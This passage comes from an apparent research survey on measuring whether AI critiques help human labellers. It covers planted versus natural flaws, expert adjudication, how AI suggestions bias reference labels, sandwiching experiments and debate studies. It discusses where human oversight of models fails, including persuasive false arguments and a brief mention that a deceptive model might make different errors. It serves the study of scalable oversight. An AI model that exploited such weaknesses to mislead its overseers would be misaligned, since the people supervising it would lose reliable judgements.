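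*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested those assumptions directly, using 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job. The researchers made 408 copies with one seeded error each, and measured an error's difficulty by how long a program ran on average before it failed. Seeded and natural errors both ranged from easy to very hard, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds were about equally difficult overall. However, errors of the same type differed greatly in difficulty, and a seeded error occasionally corrected a natural one. The similar overall difficulty is encouraging, but the experiment only measured when programs fail, and a bug that makes a program fail at once may still be hard for a reader to see.

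### Whether artificial bugs predict the detection of real ones

Planted flaws are good enough for comparing labellers with and without help if whatever improves detection of planted flaws also improves detection of natural ones, even if the two kinds aren't equally hard to detect. Software researchers have studied a similar question, whether the tests that catch more mutants also catch more real bugs. Mutants are copies of a program that each contain one small change made by rule, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to".

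Just and colleagues made 230,000 mutants of five Java programs and compared them with the 357 real bugs. For each real bug, they took two test sets that differed only by the test that exposed the bug, and checked whether that test also caught additional mutants. It did for 73% of the bugs. Another 10% would have required new or stronger rules for making mutants. The remaining 17% had no counterpart among the mutants, which the researchers regard as an inherent limit of the method. Some of these bugs came from the choice of algorithm, which no small edit to a correct program would reproduce. Still, test sets that caught more mutants tended to catch more real bugs, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the program each set ran.

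A randomly chosen mutant is a much poorer stand-in for a real bug. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real bugs by how many tests failed and why. About half of the real bugs had at least one mutant that closely matched them, but only about 10% of the mutants closely matched a real bug.

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) set out to replicate two earlier studies that had cast doubt on such measures. One of those studies found that the link between catching mutants and catching real bugs largely disappeared among test sets of the same size. Larger sets catch more of both. Longer critiques could likewise catch more flaws of both kinds, so a fair comparison of two critics would hold the number of claims constant.

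Zhao and colleagues had 11 language models write over 100,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs. They found little sign that size explained the link in this case. When the models wrote tests for code that was free of bugs, mutants helped show which model's tests were better. When the code might already contain a bug, the method did not apply, because mutant testing uses only tests that the unaltered program passes and so throws out the tests that would expose an existing bug. Labellers usually work with answers that may already contain errors, so if an experimenter scores them only on the planted flaw, a labeller who finds a natural one gets no credit for it.

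Hand-planted bugs may differ from real ones more than mutants do. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real bugs, while hand-planted bugs seemed harder to detect than real ones. McAleese and colleagues also observed that planted bugs were harder to detect. But planted bugs aren't always harder. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) excluded the simulated bugs in a widely used collection because tests detected 60% of them on average, which the researchers considered too easy. People who plant flaws by hand choose how hard to make them, so there is no reason to expect a consistent bias toward harder or easier flaws.

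If planted flaws were harder or easier to find than natural ones by the same amount for every method, the recall figures would be distorted, but the best method might still come out ahead. A more serious problem arises if planting makes flaws hard for one method and easy for another. Roy, Pandey and colleagues (2018) found this problem in LAVA's bugs, which a program triggers only when its input contains one particular 32-bit number. A tool that tries random inputs will almost never produce that number, but a tool that works through the program's branches systematically can target it directly. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022), a comparison of eight bug-finding tools, adds that inserted bugs tend to lie on the main path through a program, which also skews the results.

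In assisted labelling, planted flaws may be easier for the critic to find than for people. For example, a flaw that depends on an obscure fact about a software library may be easy for a model trained on the documentation and nearly impossible for a contractor. Natural flaws may be harder for the critic than for people, particularly if the critic and the model that wrote the answer have similar gaps in their knowledge. If so, an experiment with planted flaws will overstate how much the critic improves label accuracy.

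### When flaws are rare

In ordinary labelling, most answers have no serious flaw, but in a planted-flaw experiment half or all of them may. People searching for something rare, such as a weapon in X-rayed luggage, tend to miss a larger share of targets than people who see targets often. Labellers who know there is a flaw to find also have a good reason to keep looking.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of answers in which specialists have marked the errors, offers a small piece of evidence on expectations. In one part, doctors assessed GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions, which the researchers had chosen so that the model was wrong on 80% of them. The doctors did not know this for the first 149 questions, but before the last 170 the researchers told them that the model got only 20% right.

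| | First 149 questions | Last 170 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 agreed with the model | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Clinician 1 agreed with the answer key | 45.6% | 57.6% |
| Other clinicians agreed with the model | 53.7% | 54.1% |
| Other clinicians agreed with the answer key | 53.7% | 54.1% |

Clinician 1, a medical resident who assessed every question, became more sceptical and more accurate after the warning, while the other clinicians, who divided the questions between them, did not change. Clinician 1's changes are only just statistically significant, and practice could also explain them because the questions without a warning always came first. The share of flawed answers was meant to be the same throughout, so this tested the effect of what reviewers expect, not of how often they meet a flaw.

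A critic's reports are also less trustworthy when flaws are rare, even if the critic and the labellers behave as before. Suppose a critic reports a serious flaw in 80% of flawed answers and in 10% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 answers are flawed, it makes 400 correct reports and 50 false ones, so 89% of its reports are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 are flawed, it makes 40 correct reports and 95 false ones, so only 30% are right. Labellers who believed every report would do well in the first case and badly in the second. An experiment in which half the answers are flawed would therefore show little sign of over-reliance. To detect it, the experimenter would have to include sound answers in about the proportion that labellers see at work.

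### From noticing a flaw to choosing an answer

An original answer and its tampered copy differ only in the planted flaw, so a labeller who notices the flaw has nothing else to weigh. Real pairs are harder to judge, and simple arithmetic shows how much difference this can make.

Let *r* be the chance that a labeller notices any given flaw, and suppose that labellers who notice nothing choose at random. With an original and a tampered copy, they are right whenever they notice the flaw and half the time when they don't, so their accuracy is

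*r* + (1 − *r*)/2 = (1 + *r*)/2.

Saunders and colleagues found that recall rose from 27% to 45% with misleading summaries. Under these assumptions, that 18-point rise would raise accuracy on such pairs by nine points, from 63.5% to 72.5%.

Now suppose both answers have a flaw, one serious and one minor. Labellers who notice only one flaw choose the other answer, and labellers who notice both choose correctly. Noticing only the minor flaw leads to the wrong choice. Accuracy is now

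*r*² + *r*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)²/2 = (1 + *r*²)/2,

and the same gain in recall raises it from 53.6% to 60.1%, or 6.5 points. If the help made labellers more likely to notice only the minor flaw, accuracy would fall from 53.6% to 47.1%, which is worse than guessing.

The two answers in a real pair also differ in ways other than their flaws. One may contain a small error but explain its method clearly, while the other is correct but ignores half of the request. A labeller has to decide how much each of these matters. A list of flaws doesn't help with that, and it may draw attention away from what an answer does well. The competition programs on which McAleese and colleagues' critic failed to help significantly were closer to real pairs, because ChatGPT had written both programs and neither was an edited copy of the other. That experiment differed from the others in several ways, so it does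 not prove that the form of the pairs caused the result. Running the same labellers and critic on tampered pairs and on real pairs from the same tasks would show how much of the benefit carries over.

### Making the flaws more natural

McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle errors, which they expect to be closer to the errors models normally make. Recchia and colleagues used a simpler method and prompted a model to write the errors. They had GPT-4 draft flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions, then asked specialists to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with a calculator and internet access. The specialists changed 165 of the 198 drafts. For a set of mathematics and science problems, the researchers started with 187 expert solutions, checked GPT-4's altered versions by hand, and kept 95. Some of the rejected cases had faults in the original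 material, but in others GPT-4 had not produced a reasonable error. A newer model might need less correction.

Even a model that writes subtle errors may not write natural ones. Two bugs can look alike in the code but have quite different effects when the program runs. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes tools that overlook this difference. They use machine learning to plant bugs that look like real ones, on the assumption that this makes them realistic. An error that a model makes on request may also differ from one it makes because it misunderstands the subject. In the second case, the model may explain the wrong answer confidently and consistently, which could be more persuasive to a labeller.

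The other remedy is to collect errors that models have already made and pay specialists to mark them. Across its five datasets, *FindTheFlaws* combines this approach with planting flaws.

| Dataset | Where the errors came from | How people located and checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA: 95 problems in mathematics, science and finance | GPT-4 altered a correct solution | The researchers checked the error, its step and its explanation |
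| GPQA Diamond Plus: 191 graduate-level science questions | GPT-4 drafted an argument for a wrong answer and specialists revised it | A specialist marked the first wrong step |
| Python650: 648 programming problems | GPT-4 put a bug into half of the programs and wrote arguments for and against each program | Tests confirmed the bugs, two programmers judged each program and its arguments, and a computer scientist settled disputes |
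| Adversarial MedQA: 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians assessed each answer, and the researchers compared their choices with the exam's key |
| CELS: 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both sides of each question | Two or three specialists checked every sentence |

Only the medical set consists entirely of natural mistakes. The CELS errors are between planted and natural, since nobody asked the models for errors, but half of the arguments had to support the worse answer. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that introducing flaws is somewhat artificial, and that a deceptive model might make different errors from any of these.

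Natural errors take a long time to mark, and specialists often disagree about them. The clinicians reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question, and the researchers set aside 97 of the 319 medical questions because neither clinician had chosen the key's answer. In CELS, about 18% of sentences drew a complaint from only one specialist, and the researchers excluded these from their tests. Such exclusions make the reference more reliable, but they also remove flaws that even specialists find hard to judge, so the remaining errors are again ones that people were able to catch.

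The collection also gives a reason to include flaws that leave the final answer unchanged. Some of the programming arguments reached the wrong verdict on a program, while others reached the right verdict for bad reasons. In a test, human experts' accounts of the error matched the reference for 59.6% of the first kind but only 26.4% of the second. Real disagreement about what the error was may partly explain the lower figure. If planted flaws always produce a wrong result, they will leave out many of the cases reviewers find hardest.

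Marked natural flaws can also help correct the results of planted-flaw experiments. In an exercise by NIST, the US standards institute, software tools found a larger share of some types of inserted bugs than of others. If AI help varies in the same way, an experimenter can measure the gain separately for each type of flaw and weight it by how common that type is among natural flaws. Suppose critiques raise recall by 30 points for arithmetic errors and by 5 points for unmet requirements. If 80% of the planted flaws are arithmetic errors and the rest are unmet requirements, the average gain is 25 points. If only 30% of the natural flaws are arithmetic errors, the expected gain on natural flaws is 12.5 points. The correction is only partial, because flaws of the same type can differ widely in difficulty, as the error-seeding experiment showed. It also can't estimate the gain for a type of flaw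 that nobody planted.

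## Expert review as the reference

No record exists of the natural flaws in ordinary answers, so an experimenter who wants to score labels on them needs someone to decide which answer in each pair is better. Usually a group of experts decides, a process researchers call adjudication. Adjudication lets an experiment use the same kinds of answers that labellers see at work, but the reference is then another human judgement and may contain some of the mistakes it is used to detect.

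### How to run an adjudication

For this purpose, an expert is anyone who judges the pairs more accurately than the labellers do. The advantage may come from training, more time or better tools. Saunders and colleagues suggest creating this advantage deliberately by limiting the labellers' time or hiring labellers without the relevant knowledge, while better-informed people supply the ground truth. Qualifications alone don't guarantee an advantage. The clinicians who assessed medical exam questions for *FindTheFlaws* agreed with the exam's answer key only about half the time. Experimenters can check whether their experts are more accurate than the labellers by mixing in some pairs with known answers.

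At least two experts should judge each pair separately and record their verdicts before discussing it, so that the verdicts are independent. The experts should also be blind to which labels had AI help, because an expert who likes the idea of AI critiques might judge assisted labels more leniently. The simplest way to prevent this is to show experts only the request and the two answers, in random order, and have software compare their verdicts with the labels afterwards.

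The experimenter should decide in advance what to do when experts disagree. A third expert can decide, or the experimenter can exclude the pair. Excluded pairs tend to be the hardest, so the experimenter should report how many there were and whether including them changes the result. Experts also need to be able to answer "equally good" or "cannot tell", because if they are forced to choose, the experimenter can't distinguish their guesses from their judgments.

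Finally, the experimenter should report how often the experts' first verdicts agreed, with a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa is a common one:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two experts had judged at random but kept the same overall proportions of each verdict. Suppose two experts agree on 80% of pairs and each picks the first answer half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so κ is 0.6. Now suppose they judge single answers, and each calls 90% of them sound. Chance agreement is 82%, so the same 80% gives a κ of −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

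*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) followed much of this procedure to compare two AI judges. One was JEV, an inexpensive model that outputs a verdict and probabilities but no text, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The same design would work with assisted and unassisted labellers in place of the two models.

The team selected 183 of 990 benchmark items for review: all 163 that at least one of the two judges had got wrong according to the benchmark's labels, and 20 that both had got right. They fixed the protocol before anyone judged an item. A team member then saw each question with its answers and any supporting evidence, but not the benchmark's label, the judges' verdicts or the reason for including the item. If there were two answers, their order was shuffled. The reviewer could consult reference works and run code but not use an AI assistant. The review reached no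 decisive verdict on 36 of the 183 items.

The protocol called for a second person to judge every item, but the researchers used an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, instead. On the 39 items where the model's judgment differed from the human reviewer's, one of the paper's authors made the final judgment.

| Benchmark | Items reviewed | Reviewer and AI agreed | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: which response is better, across chat, safety and reasoning | 50 | 58.0% | 0.29 |
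| JudgeBench: which response to a difficult question is correct | 91 | 83.5% | 0.74 |
| HaluEval: whether supplied evidence supports an answer | 42 | 92.9% | 0.81 |

Most of these items were already in dispute, so agreement on the full benchmarks would probably be higher. Still, the differences between tasks are large. For checking an answer against a text, a single careful reviewer was a fairly dependable reference. For general preferences, which are closest to ordinary labelling, the second opinion differed on 21 of 50 items.

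Using an AI for the second opinion may also have biased the reference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may share failure modes with the AI judges. If Claude tended to judge as GPT-6 did, it would have challenged the reviewer's verdicts against GPT-6 more often than those in its favour, and sent more of them to the author for reconsideration. This is unlikely to explain the result on JudgeBench, because the benchmark's own labels also favoured GPT-6. On the 69 items where the two judges differed, those labels favoured GPT-6 on 60, while the final human verdict favoured GPT-6 on 57 and JEV on one.

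### Five unassisted labellers instead of experts

Expert time is expensive, and in a comparison experiment they later dropped, Saunders and colleagues used the combined verdict of five unassisted labellers as the reference instead of expert review. Only critiques written by people brought a single labeller significantly closer to that verdict. Labellers also compared answers faster with assistance, but the researchers give no accuracy figures, so the model's critiques may still have had a useful effect.

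A majority vote corrects mistakes that labellers make independently, but it amplifies those that most of them make. Suppose a misleading answer looks better to everyone who misses its flaw, and each unassisted labeller has a 27% chance of noticing the flaw, as in the experiment with misleading summaries. A panel of five such labellers, deciding by majority vote, will choose the right answer only 12.6% of the time. If critiques raise a labeller's chance of noticing the flaw to 45%, the labeller's true accuracy rises by 18 percentage points. But their agreement with the panel falls from 67% to 54%, so the critiques would appear to reduce accuracy.

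Most pairs are not that misleading. If each labeller is independently right 70% of the time, the panel is right 84% of the time. If assistance then raises a labeller's accuracy from 70% to 80%, their agreement with the panel rises from 63% to 70%, which understates the benefit but gets its direction right. But developers most want critiques for answers whose flaws unassisted people tend to miss, and a panel of unassisted people is least reliable on those pairs.

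The panel may also have favoured critiques written by people, who are likely to mention flaws that other people notice. If the model's critique pointed out a flaw that all five panel members had overlooked, a labeller who acted on it would have been marked wrong. This can't fully explain the difference, because in a separate test labellers rated the model's critiques as substantially less helpful than human ones. Having a blind expert panel judge the same pairs would show how much of the difference came from the reference.

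### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues had contractors re-rate "flawless" ChatGPT answers, most of which did not involve code. The rating fell substantially in 24% of cases with a critique and 6% without one. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% covers flawless answers in general, so we can't conclude from these rates that critiques made people four times as likely to find a serious problem.

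To compare the 24% with the 6% found without critiques, we would have to multiply the 24% by the share of answers in which the critic reported a problem. McAleese and colleagues do not give that share. If it was half, contractors confirmed a serious problem in 12% of all the answers the critic reviewed. If it was a quarter, they confirmed one in 6%, the same as without critiques.

The critic may also have been good at picking out suspicious answers, whether or not its explanations were useful. Suppose contractors given only the flagged answers, without the critiques, would have rated 15% of them poorly. The critiques would then account for 9 of the 18 points between 6% and 24%, and the choice of answers for the other 9. Which flagged answers are reviewed also matters. When the researchers prioritized tasks whose critiques their reward model scored highly, contractors caught problems more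 often and saw fewer invented ones.

Contractors who read the critique were not blind, because they judged whether it was right after reading a case against the answer and none in its favour. Some of the 24% may therefore be false alarms that the contractors believed. This method is a reasonable way to find errors in training data, since a developer can double-check the answers whose ratings fell. As a measure of accuracy it is circular, because the person deciding whether the label was right read the same critique that may have misled the labeller.

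Hiding critiques from the experts can also make the reference wrong. An expert who has never heard of an obscure bug may miss it, and the assisted labeller who correctly acted on the critique will then be marked wrong. One solution is to have experts judge each pair twice, first without any critique. They then see every flaw that anyone has alleged, with or without AI help, rewritten in one style and mixed with some false claims, and check each claim before giving a second verdict. If assistance improves accuracy against both sets of verdicts, the finding is fairly secure. If it does so only against the second, the experimenter can check how many false claims the experts accepted to judge whether they were informed or merely persuaded.

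### Reviewing only the disagreements

Experimenters can save a great deal of expert time by having experts review only the pairs on which assisted and unassisted labellers disagree. Suppose the two groups label the same 1,000 pairs and agree on 850. Both are wrong on 80 of those 850, but these errors go unnoticed because nobody reviews them. Experts review the other 150 and side with the assisted labellers on 90 and the unassisted labellers on 60. We assume for now that the experts are right.

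| | Assisted | Unassisted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 850 pairs where the groups agree | 770 | 770 | 0 |
| Right on the 150 pairs where they disagree | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| True accuracy | 86% | 83% | 3 points |
| Accuracy if every agreement counts as right | 94% | 91% | 3 points |

The difference is correct because when both groups chose the same answer for a pair, that pair adds the same amount to each group's score, whichever label is right. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 points, and reviewing the other 850 pairs would not narrow it. If the only question is whether help improved accuracy, and by how many points, the experts' time is best spent on the disagreements.

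However, both accuracy levels are eight points too high, and some conclusions depend on them. In the reported figures, assistance cut the error rate from 9% to 6%, a reduction of a third. The actual error rate fell from 17% to 14%, or by about 18%. The reported levels would also badly mislead a developer deciding whether the labels are good enough to train on.

Having experts also review a random sample of the agreements fixes most of this. If they review 170 of the 850 and find 16 wrong, the estimate for all 850 is 80 wrong, and the two estimated accuracies return to 86% and 83%, give or take about 3 points. This takes 320 reviews instead of 1,000. Mixing the sampled agreements with the disagreements also keeps experts from assuming that every pair is a close call.

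This shortcut works for preference labels because there are only two choices, so if the groups disagree and one answer is better, one group must be right. When labellers give ratings or choose among several options, both groups can be wrong in different ways, and experts who must side with one of them will count a wrong label as correct.

### Rechecking an answer key only where it is challenged

A similar-looking shortcut is badly biased. An experimenter scores new labels against old gold labels, suspects that some of the gold labels are wrong, and asks experts to recheck only those that the new labels contradict. Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this kind of procedure discrepant analysis. Every contradicted item already counts as an error for the new labels, so the recheck can raise their score but never lower it. When a new label matches a mistaken gold label, no one rechecks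 it, and it still counts as correct.

Rechecking only the gold labels that differ from the new labels raises the score of even random labels. Suppose 910 of 1,000 gold labels are right, and someone produces new labels by tossing a coin. The new labels will differ from about 500 gold labels, including about 45 of the 90 mistaken ones. Correcting those 45 raises the new labels' score from 50% to 54.5%, although their true accuracy is still 50%.

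In a test of AI help, the bias would favour whichever group's labels prompted the recheck. If experts reviewed only the gold labels that assisted labellers had contradicted, they would find cases where the assisted labellers were right, but miss those where only the unassisted labellers were. For a fair comparison, experts should recheck every gold label that either group contradicts, and the experimenter should score both groups against the corrected labels.

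Li and colleagues did this with their two AI judges. Both judges contradicted the benchmark's label on 26 of 240 HaluEval answers, and the human verdict agreed with the judges on 24 of those. The benchmark had labelled most of these 24 answers as unsupported by the evidence when the evidence supported them.

| 240 HaluEval answers | JEV | GPT-6 | JEV minus GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original labels | 87.5% | 86.7% | +0.8 points |
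| Accuracy after human corrections | 95.8% | 98.3% | −2.5 points |

The change in the comparison is credible because the judges gave the same answer wherever neither contradicted the label. The higher accuracies are less certain because the reviewers checked only six of the 204 labels that both judges had matched. All six were correct, but a random six would all be correct about a quarter of the time even if a fifth of the 204 were wrong. Li and colleagues therefore describe the corrected figures as a sensitivity analysis rather than new estimates of accuracy.

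### References made with AI help

Blinding experts to the labels is not enough if they have an AI assistant of their own. Busy reviewers may start from a model's suggested verdict and correct it where necessary. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how this affects a reference. They asked crowdworkers to mark which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 quotations from community discussions about health and vaccination in New York. Five people read each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them marked it. One group worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1.

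The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when people worked without suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when people saw those labels, depending on how the interface presented them. The effect was as clear when a note said that the suggestions came from AI. When the interface highlighted the suggested labels in advance, the share that all five people accepted rose from 8% to 38%.

The researchers then scored the models using each set of majority labels as ground truth. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

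| Model scored | Against unassisted people | Against people who had seen its suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both columns, so the whole increase came from the change in the reference. A majority vote gave little protection because everyone had seen the same suggestions. One theme, people basing their decisions on data, appeared 4 times in the unassisted reference and 19 times in the one made with GPT-4's help.

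The experiment shows that a reference made this way can't be used to find out whether the assistant is right. In a study of assisted preference labels, labellers who followed the assistant would appear accurate partly because the experts had followed it too. The results don't show that the assisted labels were worse, because the themes were open to interpretation and GPT-4 may sometimes have been right where the unassisted majority was wrong. The crowdworkers also weren't experts, and Schroeder and colleagues point out that specialists might be harder to sway.

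People also accept wrong suggestions when the task has a clear right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. When participants had to supply the correct figure for any suggestion they rejected, they made fewer corrections and let more errors through. Participants sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those enthusiastic about it. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

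An adjudication form can easily create the same incentive if it requires experts to write a justification only when they overrule a suggested verdict, because agreeing is then quicker. Asking for a justification in every case removes that difference, and McAleese and colleagues had contractors explain all their ratings of critiques, partly so that others could check the work. The influence of experts' attitudes is harder to remove, so if experts see AI suggestions, the reference may depend on whom the experimenter recruited.

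High agreement among experts who see the same suggestions doesn't show that they are right because, as with labellers, shared suggestions raise agreement even when the suggestions are wrong. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people correcting a machine's labels made errors that were more systematic than those of people working alone.

Giving the experts a different model from the one that helped the labellers does not necessarily solve the problem. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's (F1 of 0.62) better than they matched those of unassisted people, so models from different companies can evidently share labelling tendencies that people do not. Experts who need AI help to judge the answers can at least record a verdict before they see any suggestion. The experimenter can then score the labels against the experts' verdicts from before and after the AI's help, and see how much of the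 measured benefit depends on its suggestions to the experts.

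## Non-experts helped by a model on questions with withheld answers

If experts settle the answer key before the experiment begins, the AI assistant can't sway them as it could if they judged alongside it. Experimenters can then withhold the key from the labellers and score their answers with and without help against it. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a type of experiment along these lines, which she called sandwiching because the model is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another. Researchers use sandwiching to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where the systems outperform their supervisors.

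### Three roles and a ban on expert help

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the three roles. The non-experts understand the purpose of the task but lack knowledge or skill needed to do it reliably. The model has most of that knowledge but doesn't apply it reliably. The experts can do the task and judge whether someone else has done it well.

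The non-experts try to get good work out of the model, using the method the researchers want to test. They may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written, and they decide for themselves when the results are good enough. The experts examine the results only after that, and compare them with what the model achieves under expert supervision. If the method failed, the researchers revise it and run another trial.

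As an example, Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical texts. The model has learned from a great deal of medical research, but also from outdated studies and strangers' opinions on the internet. The non-experts might accept only advice that the model gives consistently and can support with reasonable evidence. Clinicians would then check how often that advice was right.

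The non-experts are not allowed expert help because the aim is to find a method that works on the first attempt, when no expert is available to catch mistakes. If the non-experts saw the experts' verdicts along the way, they could keep adjusting their approach until it scored well on that particular task.

### Missing knowledge, a missing text or too little time

An experimenter can create non-experts by asking people questions that require training they don't have, hiding a text that contains the answer, or giving them too little time to read it. Hiding a text is popular because it works on anyone and the experimenter can reveal the text afterwards.

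These handicaps limit people's ability to check the assistant in different ways. People who haven't seen a story can still understand any sentence from it, so one genuine quotation may settle the question. People short of time can check any single claim but not all of them, like a labeller with a long answer to read. People who lack training may not be able to tell whether an explanation is sound even after studying it. The contractors who missed bugs because they didn't know a software library had this problem, and a method that works with a hidden story might not have helped them.

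### Exam questions and five-minute stories

Bowman and colleagues tested a very simple method, letting people chat with a language model however they liked. One task used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, many of them on specialised academic or professional subjects. The other used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words. A story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. The model had 52 billion parameters, and Anthropic had trained it to be helpful in conversation.

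Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, so any benefit from practice would have made the assistant look less useful.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
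| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model scored 18 points higher than people alone on the exam questions and 28 points higher on the stories. They also beat the model's best solo score by about 10 points on each task, which shows complementarity as well as uplift.

The human results come from only four participants per task. The researchers excluded one person from each group who scored far higher than the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Sandwiching requires participants less capable than the model, so the exclusions are defensible, but they removed the people the assistant was least likely to help. With them included, average accuracy without help would have been 62.6% on MMLU and 56.7% on QuALITY.

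The experiment also relaxed Cotra's proposal in three ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. An existing answer key replaced expert review. The software revealed the right answer after each question, which let participants learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Nobody would have that feedback when supervising a model on questions with unknown answers. The feedback probably made little difference here, since accuracy with the model improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

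Overconfidence was a more serious problem. With the model's help, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The combined vote, which gave more weight to confident answers, reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions. Those 84 included 16 of its 22 errors. On QuALITY, 11 of the 14 errors were made with near-certainty. A developer who sent only doubtful labels to experts would have missed most of the mistakes. Part of the excess confidence probably comes from the voting formula, which multiplies the four people's probabilities as if they were independent, although all four had consulted the same model. But individuals also accepted false claims that sounded plausible, because they knew too little about the subject to question them.

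### How far copying the model would go

People helped by the model scored higher than the model alone, which suggests that they could tell when it was wrong. But they could also have scored higher by answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest, without evaluating those answers.

Suppose participants know the answers to a share *k* of the exam questions, and know which ones those are. Without help, they guess among four options on the others, so their accuracy is

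*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

An accuracy of 57.2% implies that *k* is about 43%. With help, they still answer those questions themselves. If the model is right 57.2% of the time on the remaining 57%, their accuracy rises to

0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 = 75.6%.

The participants scored 75.4%. The estimate is closer to this than its assumptions justify, because people are sometimes wrong about what they know and the model was probably weaker on questions that people also found hard. Still, it shows that an 18-point uplift is possible without any skill at catching the model's mistakes.

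In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) proposed this explanation after reanalysing the conversations from the experiment. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before correct answers and 5.6 before wrong ones, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model produced the same pattern. This isn't conclusive, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more errors whatever strategy people used. But if careful cross-examination had produced most of the gain, we might expect longer conversations to lead to more accurate answers.

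The pattern did not appear on QuALITY. Participants had no prior knowledge of the stories, and they often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. QuALITY therefore offers better evidence that people were checking the model's claims, though checking was also easiest on this task.

Under the copying strategy, people correctly answer the fraction *k* of questions they know and copy the model's answers to the rest. If the model's accuracy is *m* on both groups of questions, people with the model are more accurate than the model alone by *k*(1 − *m*). This advantage disappears when the questions are so difficult that people know none of the answers, which is when developers most need scalable oversight.

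### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Between 2022 and 2024, four studies used QuALITY to test debate, in which two advisers argue for different answers and a less informed person, the judge, chooses between them. Each question had two answer choices, one correct and one tempting but wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations that professional writers had chosen to support each answer, and some saw the story, the quotations and the writers' arguments. Quotations improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. The researchers suspected this was because the two writers had worked independently and neither had pointed out faults in the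 other's case.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested that idea by adding rebuttals, which did not help either. This time the judges were 16 freelancers who had done well in a trial. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could decline to answer. When the scoring rewarded them for declining unless they were at least 75% sure, they gave fewer wrong answers, with or without the arguments.

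In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges never had access to the story and saw only short extracts that the debaters chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters were members of New York University's debate team. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judgments were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters and consultants were people, but not when they were GPT-4.

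Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a benefit from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, to write 16 versions of each argument and pick the most persuasive one.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Comparison | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single arguments | 90 seconds | Same quotations, no arguments | No improvement | Highest of the three groups |
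| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | Five minutes | Same kind of quotations, no arguments | 72.2% | 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | One adviser, wrong half the time | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | None | One adviser, wrong half the time | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo debaters | None | One adviser, wrong half the time | 88% | 78% |
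| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo debaters | None | Question and options only | 88% | 60% |

The results seem to conflict because the studies made different comparisons. The experiments that showed no benefit measured what arguments added for judges who already had quotations and could look at the story themselves. The 28-point gain was relative to judges who saw only the question, so much of it may come from reading relevant parts of the story.

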